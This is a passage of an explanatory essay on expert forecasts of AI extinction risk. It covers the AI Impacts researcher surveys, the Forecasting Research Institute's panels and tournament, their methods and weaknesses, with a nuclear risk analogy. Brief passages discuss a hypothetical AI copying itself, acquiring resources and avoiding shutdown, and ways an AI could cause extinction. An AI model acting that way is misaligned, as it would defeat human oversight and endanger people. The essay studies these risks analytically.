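Later analysts kept the trees and revised their inputs. In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, an assessment of five US plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had used. By then engineers had recognised failures that the 1975 study had largely missed, such as leaks caused by failed seals on the coolant pumps, and more ways for trouble in one system to disable another. They had also found new ways for operators to rescue a plant during an accident, which lowered the risk. The report advised caution about any estimated frequency of core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the models might still be incomplete.

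Regulators also began to learn from near misses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes an NRC project that screened 19,400 reports of events at plants between 1969 and 1979 and identified 52 that had significantly raised the risk of core damage. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. Smaller accidents provide more data. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) estimates that events costing at least $20 million occurred about once every 300 reactor-years between 1990 and 2011. Most of these were not meltdowns, so estimating how often a smaller event would become one still requires a model.

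The NRC now uses this kind of analysis throughout its work, alongside engineering judgement. Rasmussen's team already relied on experts' judgement for many individual steps where data were lacking, but as Lewis and colleagues noted, nobody gave a subjective probability for a core melt as a whole.

That made the study much easier to correct than the 1957 poll. Anyone who doubted the poll's 1 in a million could only offer a different number. Lewis's group could show that another way of averaging changed the result of the control-rod calculation 500-fold. The NRC could also require tests of specific parts that the analysis showed to be important. The study had found a pair of valves whose failure would let radioactive material bypass the containment, and had calculated that testing them monthly would cut the risk about twentyfold. By 1978 the reactors concerned had dealt with the problem. None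 of this required agreement on the total risk, which remained in doubt until reactors had accumulated thousands more years of operation. AI researchers have no shared model of this kind, so surveys usually ask them to estimate the total risk directly.

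## The survey of AI authors on human extinction

The best-known survey asking AI researchers about the total risk is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It is the source of the often-repeated claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction from AI. Katja Grace leads it at AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, and ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, but they had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The latest published figures therefore date from October 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

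### Invitations and responses in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses.

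Respondents could receive $50 or have it donated to charity for completing a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The team had first tested the invitation on small groups with and without payment, and people offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it hard for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about risk.

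To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. It also wrote several versions of some questions and assigned them at random to test whether small changes in wording affected the answers. Only 655 people answered one version of the extinction question because the others received a different version. The low number has caused some confusion because it can look as if most respondents skipped the question. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

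### The extinction questions

The survey included three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

Every respondent received a separate question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to assume that it will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

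| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

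Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. The last column shows that the two groups differed much less than the medians suggest. People tend to answer in round numbers. If 51% say 10% or more, the median is 10%, and if only 47% do, it drops to the next popular answer, 5%. A gap of four points between groups of this size would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. But the same two medians had appeared in 2022, so the wording may have had some effect, perhaps because a disaster is easier to imagine once someone has named a cause.

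The mean for the question about "future AI advances" with no time limit was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because some people gave very high answers. The mean for an "extremely bad" effect was only 9%, even though that question assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should make disaster more likely, if anything. People may have given less to the worst outcome because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Some may also have counted disempowerment as merely "on balance bad".

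News reports often shortened the result to a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Grace concedes in the FAQ that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in free-text answers, and she has the impression that AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction.

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which is far more risk than anyone would accept from a power station. Of the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

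The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though the survey's central forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The team invited authors from only two conferences in 2022, but in 2023 authors from those two held much the same views as the rest, so the wider range of venues probably doesn't explain the fall.

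### The spread of the answers

The researchers' answers differed greatly, which the medians don't show. Kauk examined the 1,321 individual answers about "future AI advances" and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. About one researcher in twenty therefore answered 70% or more, and these answers alone account for at least 3.5 points of the 16.2% mean (5% × 70%).

The respondents don't agree even on the order of magnitude of the risk. They split almost evenly, 47% to 53%, over whether the chance is at least 10%. Someone who wants to defer to these experts could find hundreds who think the risk should dominate AI policy and at least several dozen who put it at zero.

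The 241 language models that Kauk questioned gave much more similar answers, with a median of 10%. Their standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers. It was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026 and 3.4 for those released from then on. A person who consults several chatbots will probably get an answer near 10% from each, and could easily take this for the settled view of the field. Kauk warns that AI systems may in this way convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

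### Leading questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

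Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She also pointed out that half the respondents saw a list of more everyday risks before extinction came up.

The results only partly support the critics. Estimates of disaster were lowest on the question that required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated them. The three versions about extinction didn't state the assumption, although everyone had read it earlier in the questionnaire. As for van Erven's complaint, one version does name a cause, human inability to control AI, and its estimates were no lower. But it doesn't specify how people would lose control or what the AI would be able to do, so respondents may have imagined very different events.

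Van Erven also fears that talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent problems. That doesn't seem to have happened to the survey's respondents. Of the 1,345 who rated 11 possible harms over the next 30 years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

Some researchers suspect that the survey's funders influenced its questions. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded it, and AI Impacts has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on the dangers of AI. Grace says she has little reason to please anyone because funding for this kind of work has been easy to find. She also says she has written a well-regarded case against expecting extinction from AI. The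 team has published its questions and anonymised data, which allowed Kauk to reanalyse the data. Publishing this material makes the results hard to distort, but it doesn't prevent a one-sided choice of questions.

### Self-selection

The more common worry is about the 85% who didn't respond. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, may therefore not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

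A low response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that about 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people receive an invitation, and a later survey from University College London got 4%. But a normal rate can still produce a biased sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives an idea of how strong self-selection can be. It reports that people who chose to attend a public event at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question. They answered more than two years later and the wording was slightly different, so self-selection only partly explains their average.

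Grace's main reply is that most people couldn't have known the survey asked about extinction when they decided whether to take it. The invitation didn't mention risk. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only three pages of questions, and extinction appeared on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. She calculates that the median would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% had all dropped out and another 5% had skipped the extinction question. In 2022 she also sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about extinction, and saw no systematic effect on response rates.

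The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the others, and women 66% as common. Neither difference seems to matter much, because researchers in industry and universities had the same median estimate for extinction, 5%, and women were only about a tenth of either group. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to respond. Those who had studied there as undergraduates had a higher median estimate, 10%, so correcting for the lower response rate would raise the overall estimate slightly.

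None of this can detect researchers who resemble the respondents in their recorded characteristics but worry less. Among respondents, 47% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. For the share among everyone invited to be only 25%, it would have to be about 21% among those who didn't respond, less than half the rate among respondents. Because the invitation was so vague, a gap that wide seems unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible. At least one sceptic, Dietterich, looked at the questions and left.

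Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised two further problems in Scientific American. She had ignored her own invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking for work, and suspected that other busy senior people would do the same. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were in fact only 69% as likely to take part as the average. But 59% of those who did take part gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the 58% among all respondents. The figure was lower, 48%, among people who had been in their field for 20 years or more. Mitchell also objected that the six venues don't include the main conferences on AI ethics. Adding four venues in 2023 didn't change the results much, but this doesn't answer her objection because none of the four specialises in ethics.

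### Little prior thought

Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Grace uses this figure to answer the charge of self-selection, since it means that people with a strong prior interest can't make up much of the sample. She also looks separately at those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", which on the questionnaire meant that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was 5%, the same as for the full sample.

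This answers one criticism well but strengthens another. If people who have hardly considered the question give the same median as the whole sample, 5% may simply be what people say when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully. They also didn't have to justify their predictions, so nobody can check their reasoning for weak steps, as Lewis's group did with Rasmussen's analysis of control rods.

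People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a higher median of 9%. If thinking improves judgement, that is a reason to take the risk more seriously. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

Grace defends the forecasts on two grounds, without claiming that they are reliable. First, the survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People used to say that none did, which would have been reassuring if true. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the stated guesses of many informed people are better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The first argument requires only that many researchers gave extinction a substantial probability, which they did. The second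 depends on whether AI researchers' guesses are better than other people's, which the survey can't show.

### Small numbers used loosely

People who aren't used to working with probabilities may write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group of college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

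Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. It would also be strange for 5% to mean almost nothing when many other respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, unless they too meant something tiny. She adds that she knows of only one study that observed the effect, and that AI researchers have more mathematical training than its participants.

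The argument about rounding is persuasive for people who have a definite small number in mind, but less so for people with only a vague sense that something is improbable, who could be using 5% just to mean "unlikely".

This problem can distort the median a lot but the mean much less. Suppose that every answer below 10% to the question about "future AI advances" really meant zero. The median would fall from 5% to zero, because 53% of respondents gave such answers. But those answers contribute at most 5.3 percentage points (53% × 10%) to the mean of 16.2%, so the mean would still be about 11% or higher. For the mean to become negligible, the researchers who gave large numbers would have to be wrong too, and loose use of small numbers can't explain an answer of 40%. They may well be wrong, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, have given much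 lower estimates.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

The clearest reason not to take the survey's numbers literally is that its automation forecasts differ by decades depending on whether respondents were asked about tasks or occupations. One group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence. Another group's combined forecast for every *occupation* reached 50% in 2116.

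Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The date given for every job should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it is 69 years later. This isn't a fluke of one sample, since the gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem more remote than reading the phrase "every task" does.

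Even a small change in how a question was asked had a large effect. For the question about tasks, half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Combining the answers adds more uncertainty, because analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps involve judgement.

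Grace regards the extinction result as robust because four questions all gave medians of 5% or 10%. However, three of the four share a long phrase about extinction and disempowerment and differ by only a few words, so they are much more alike than the questions about tasks and occupations. Only the "extremely bad" question has a substantially different format. It had the same median as the version about "future AI advances", but its mean was little more than half as high. A better test would give a random half of the researchers the lightning example and ask for answers in the form "1 in X".

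### Safety research and the pace of AI

Respondents agreed more about what to do than about the size of the risk. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Time's 2024 profile *Katja Grace* overstated this result by saying that AI researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", when 30% of respondents had not asked for more priority.

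The 70% doesn't measure fear of extinction either. The questionnaire defined safety research as work mainly intended to reduce risks from AI, and its examples included making AI systems easier for people to understand and studying how to spread the benefits of AI. The 70% could therefore have included respondents who were worried only about faulty medical software.

In the same survey, 54% of respondents rated a central worry about advanced AI, that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", as a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. And 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers therefore seem to believe both that AI carries a serious risk and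 that the public worries about it for the wrong reasons.

They were also split on what speed of AI progress over the following five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 35% choosing slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That result isn't directly comparable with the 35%, since a researcher might want to slow only the most advanced systems and be happy for the rest of AI to speed up.

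## Forecasting panels: AI specialists and superforecasters

The survey of AI authors collected quick answers without reasons. Forecasting panels question fewer people for much longer, define each event precisely and ask for written reasons. They also put the same questions to superforecasters, people who have forecast other things well, so that their answers can be compared with those of AI specialists.

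The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since the summer of 2025. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, many of whom don't build or study AI systems. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered that round's questions, including 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The panel's "experts" are therefore people who work on AI or on its effects, a broader group than researchers who publish AI papers.

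### Catastrophe forecasts in 2026

In its ninth survey wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within any five-year period. Panellists answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

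| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk estimates for the two later dates are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the estimate for 2030 is about twelve times as high. Each row assumes a particular pace of progress, so neither is an overall estimate. An expert who held both of the 2100 figures and thought slow progress three times as likely as rapid would put the total risk at 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. Quoting the panel's 10% without "if progress is rapid" omits most of what the experts were asked to assume.

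Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

Panellists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. In the rapid world, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. In the slow world, AI's share was roughly 30%. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, an engineered pandemic might well count as an AI catastrophe, so some of the disagreement about AI's share is probably about which catastrophes to attribute to AI.

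The forecasts for a smaller disaster were far higher. The institute asked for the chance that, before the end of 2050, AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies roughly a 30% chance of one by then. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fifty deaths is a low threshold, since a single airliner crash can kill more. Still, superforecasters gave the highest median forecast of the three groups, despite their reputation for being relaxed about AI.

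The public's figure for disaster was lower than the experts', but the public was also less hopeful about AI in general. A month earlier, only 42% of the public had expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public was also more pessimistic than the experts about how AI would affect people's ability to solve problems and make difficult decisions.

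### How far views moved in nine months

That earlier round, the eighth, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It repeated a question from the panel's first round, in the summer of 2025, about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture is level 9 ("of the millennium"). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part in both rounds, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

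| Average expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. Across both groups, 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level. The average rose only slightly because the upward and downward moves partly offset each other.

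The scale measures how much AI matters, for good or ill, so these changes don't necessarily mean that anyone now thinks extinction is more likely. They do suggest that superforecasters mostly no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. Both groups forecast when most of the panel would agree that AI can outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Four years earlier, superforecasters had clearly been more sceptical than experts.

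### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Until then, the most quoted figures for such risks came from one philosopher, Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*. The organisers spent about six months defining the events because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

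Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the procedure in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
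3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and people revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

Participants wrote more than five million words. They voted on which teammates' comments and explanations were the most useful, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. A promise of payment in 2100 would not be a useful incentive, so for the long-range questions they paid people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants gave their own long-range estimates separately, without a reward, and these are the figures people usually quote.

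Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the final medians. Catastrophe had the same definition as in LEAP's question, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 30 AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
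| Extinction | 29 AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The specialists' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. On extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which have a long record, experts and superforecasters gave practically the same answer, about 0.004%. This suggests that people who study disasters are not simply gloomier or worse at handling small probabilities. The two groups diverged on risks without such a record. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so the disagreement may partly reflect different views of how fragile the world is in general.

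The specialists' 2022 forecasts of catastrophe were close to what the median LEAP expert gave in 2026 for a world of rapid AI progress, and the superforecasters' were close to the 2026 figures for slow progress. The two groups disagreed about how fast AI would advance, and even more about its consequences. The specialists' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%.

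A survey after the tournament shows that different expectations about the speed of AI progress explained only part of the disagreement. The organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world as profoundly. Under that assumption, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, whereas the same people had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225% without it. The specialists' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The proportional gap between the groups therefore narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold, but most of it remained.

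In their written arguments, the teams also disagreed about how an AI could cause extinction. Sceptics emphasised the logistics of killing almost everyone. They pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and some tribes have no contact with the rest of the world, so an AI would have to go to great trouble to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. Others replied that an AI could kill people without hunting them, by using up resources they need or by changing the environment in ways that make the planet uninhabitable. Participants also disagreed about whether people would hand critical systems over to AI. Some expected caution and regulation to prevent this, while others expected people to do it for the sake of efficiency. The argument from logistics is strong against extinction in the strict sense, but much weaker against a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. It doesn't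 apply to a permanent loss of human control, which the tournament didn't ask about.

### Why the debate changed so little

Before any discussion, the specialists put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, these figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, with nearly all the movement on the specialists' side, but their figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this much narrowing, since AI safety was also getting more attention in the news at the time.

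In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants failed to converge because they looked for evidence that supported what they already thought. They argue that four months of discussion should have brought participants closer together if they had weighed the evidence methodically, and that this bias is especially likely to persist when the outcome is so distant that nobody will ever show the forecaster to be wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the far future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. But someone who sincerely believes that the danger lies decades ahead would also make extreme forecasts only for the far future. And if people can indulge their prejudices when forecasting distant outcomes, the sceptics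 could be doing so too.

The format probably made discussion harder. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory, and that the team was a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent but that others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

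The experts were volunteers willing to spend four months on the project, and about half of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That probably raised the experts' figures, but the most worried specialists may have stayed out because they thought they had better things to do. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they didn't believe in the risks at all. The 3% and 12% are medians from only 29 or 30 AI specialists, who were an unusual group.

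Members of the public whom the organisers recruited online gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, between the specialists' and superforecasters' figures. That median fell to 1 in 30 million once people had seen the odds of some familiar rare events. The organisers didn't test this effect on the specialists or superforecasters. An institute employee guessed, in a comment on the announcement, that it would be smaller for them because the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was six orders of magnitude, so even a much smaller one could matter.

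Despite their differences, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an additional $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons slightly ahead of AI only when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was not yet spending anything on these threats. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI one, but apparently also thought AI was more neglected.

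### Twenty-two people who disagreed strongly

One complaint about the tournament was that it covered too many subjects for participants to examine any of them in depth. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, to discuss only AI for eight weeks. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Because of this selection, the group's figures reflect the views of two opposed camps and don't represent superforecasters or AI researchers in general.

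The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

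Many of the participants who changed their estimates said the project's arguments weren't the reason. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

Neither lack of time nor misunderstanding explains the deadlock well. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately. Karger sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

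The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For one typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

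A little arithmetic shows why such a frightening discovery was worth so little in advance. The sceptics gave it about a 1% chance, and said that it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If *x* is the sceptics' estimate after the evaluator finds nothing, then

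0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%,

so *x* is about 0.09%. The result they fully expected would barely move them, and the one that would move them tenfold they considered very unlikely. Even after that tenfold rise they would be at 1%, still a long way from 20%.

The sceptics and the concerned group both thought that by 2100 AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas, giving this a 90% and 88% chance respectively. They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to get far beyond humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for such a system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

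The two groups' answers to these questions reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans reached them. Both are reasonable generalisations from history, and it is hard to see what evidence available by 2030 would show which applies to AI.

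The two sides came much closer on a question that covered a longer period and a broader range of outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being within the next thousand years. Karger takes this to mean that they mostly disagree about timing, which is partly right. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then. They must either expect most of the danger later or be thinking mainly of the milder outcomes. The answers don't show which, so the two groups may disagree about how bad the outcome would be as well as when it would happen.

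Many of the sceptics still considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policies as a 25% chance. If many sceptics share that view, the gap between estimates matters less for policy than its size suggests.

### Checking the forecasts in 2025

Superforecasters earned the title by forecasting political and economic events up to about two years ahead. It was unknown in 2022 whether that skill carries over to AI, but by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those outcomes with the forecasts. On four measures of AI progress, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

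| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

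In all four cases, AI did better than expected and the superforecasters were further off than the specialists. The same advances in language models contributed to all four results, so they aren't independent tests. But they are a fair reason to trust the specialists more on how quickly AI will improve.

These results don't show that specialists are better forecasters in general. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and this time the specialists were further off. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A forecaster who tended to expect fast technological progress would have done better on AI but worse on carbon capture.

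Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple assumption that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, and rules that require no knowledge of the world do well on such questions.

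The institute had hoped to find out whether the most accurate short-range forecasters were more or less worried about long-term risks, but the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of those risks were all close to zero.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the participants most and least worried about AI had made similar short-range forecasts. The results could therefore hardly show one side to be right. Predicting test scores also takes different knowledge from predicting whether an AI will have dangerous goals, or how governments will react if it does, so accuracy on benchmarks doesn't guarantee accuracy on these questions.

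Even the outcome may not settle the disagreement. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving AI to 2100, and the specialists gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1. There is also little evidence so far that skill in forecasting ordinary probabilities carries over to very small ones.

The rewards for predicting other people's forecasts were meant to provide a substitute. Participants who did this best tended to give lower risks. Among the AI specialists, the top fifth, which was only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all the specialists. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another. The method may therefore reward familiarity with other forecasters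 as much as knowledge of the subject.

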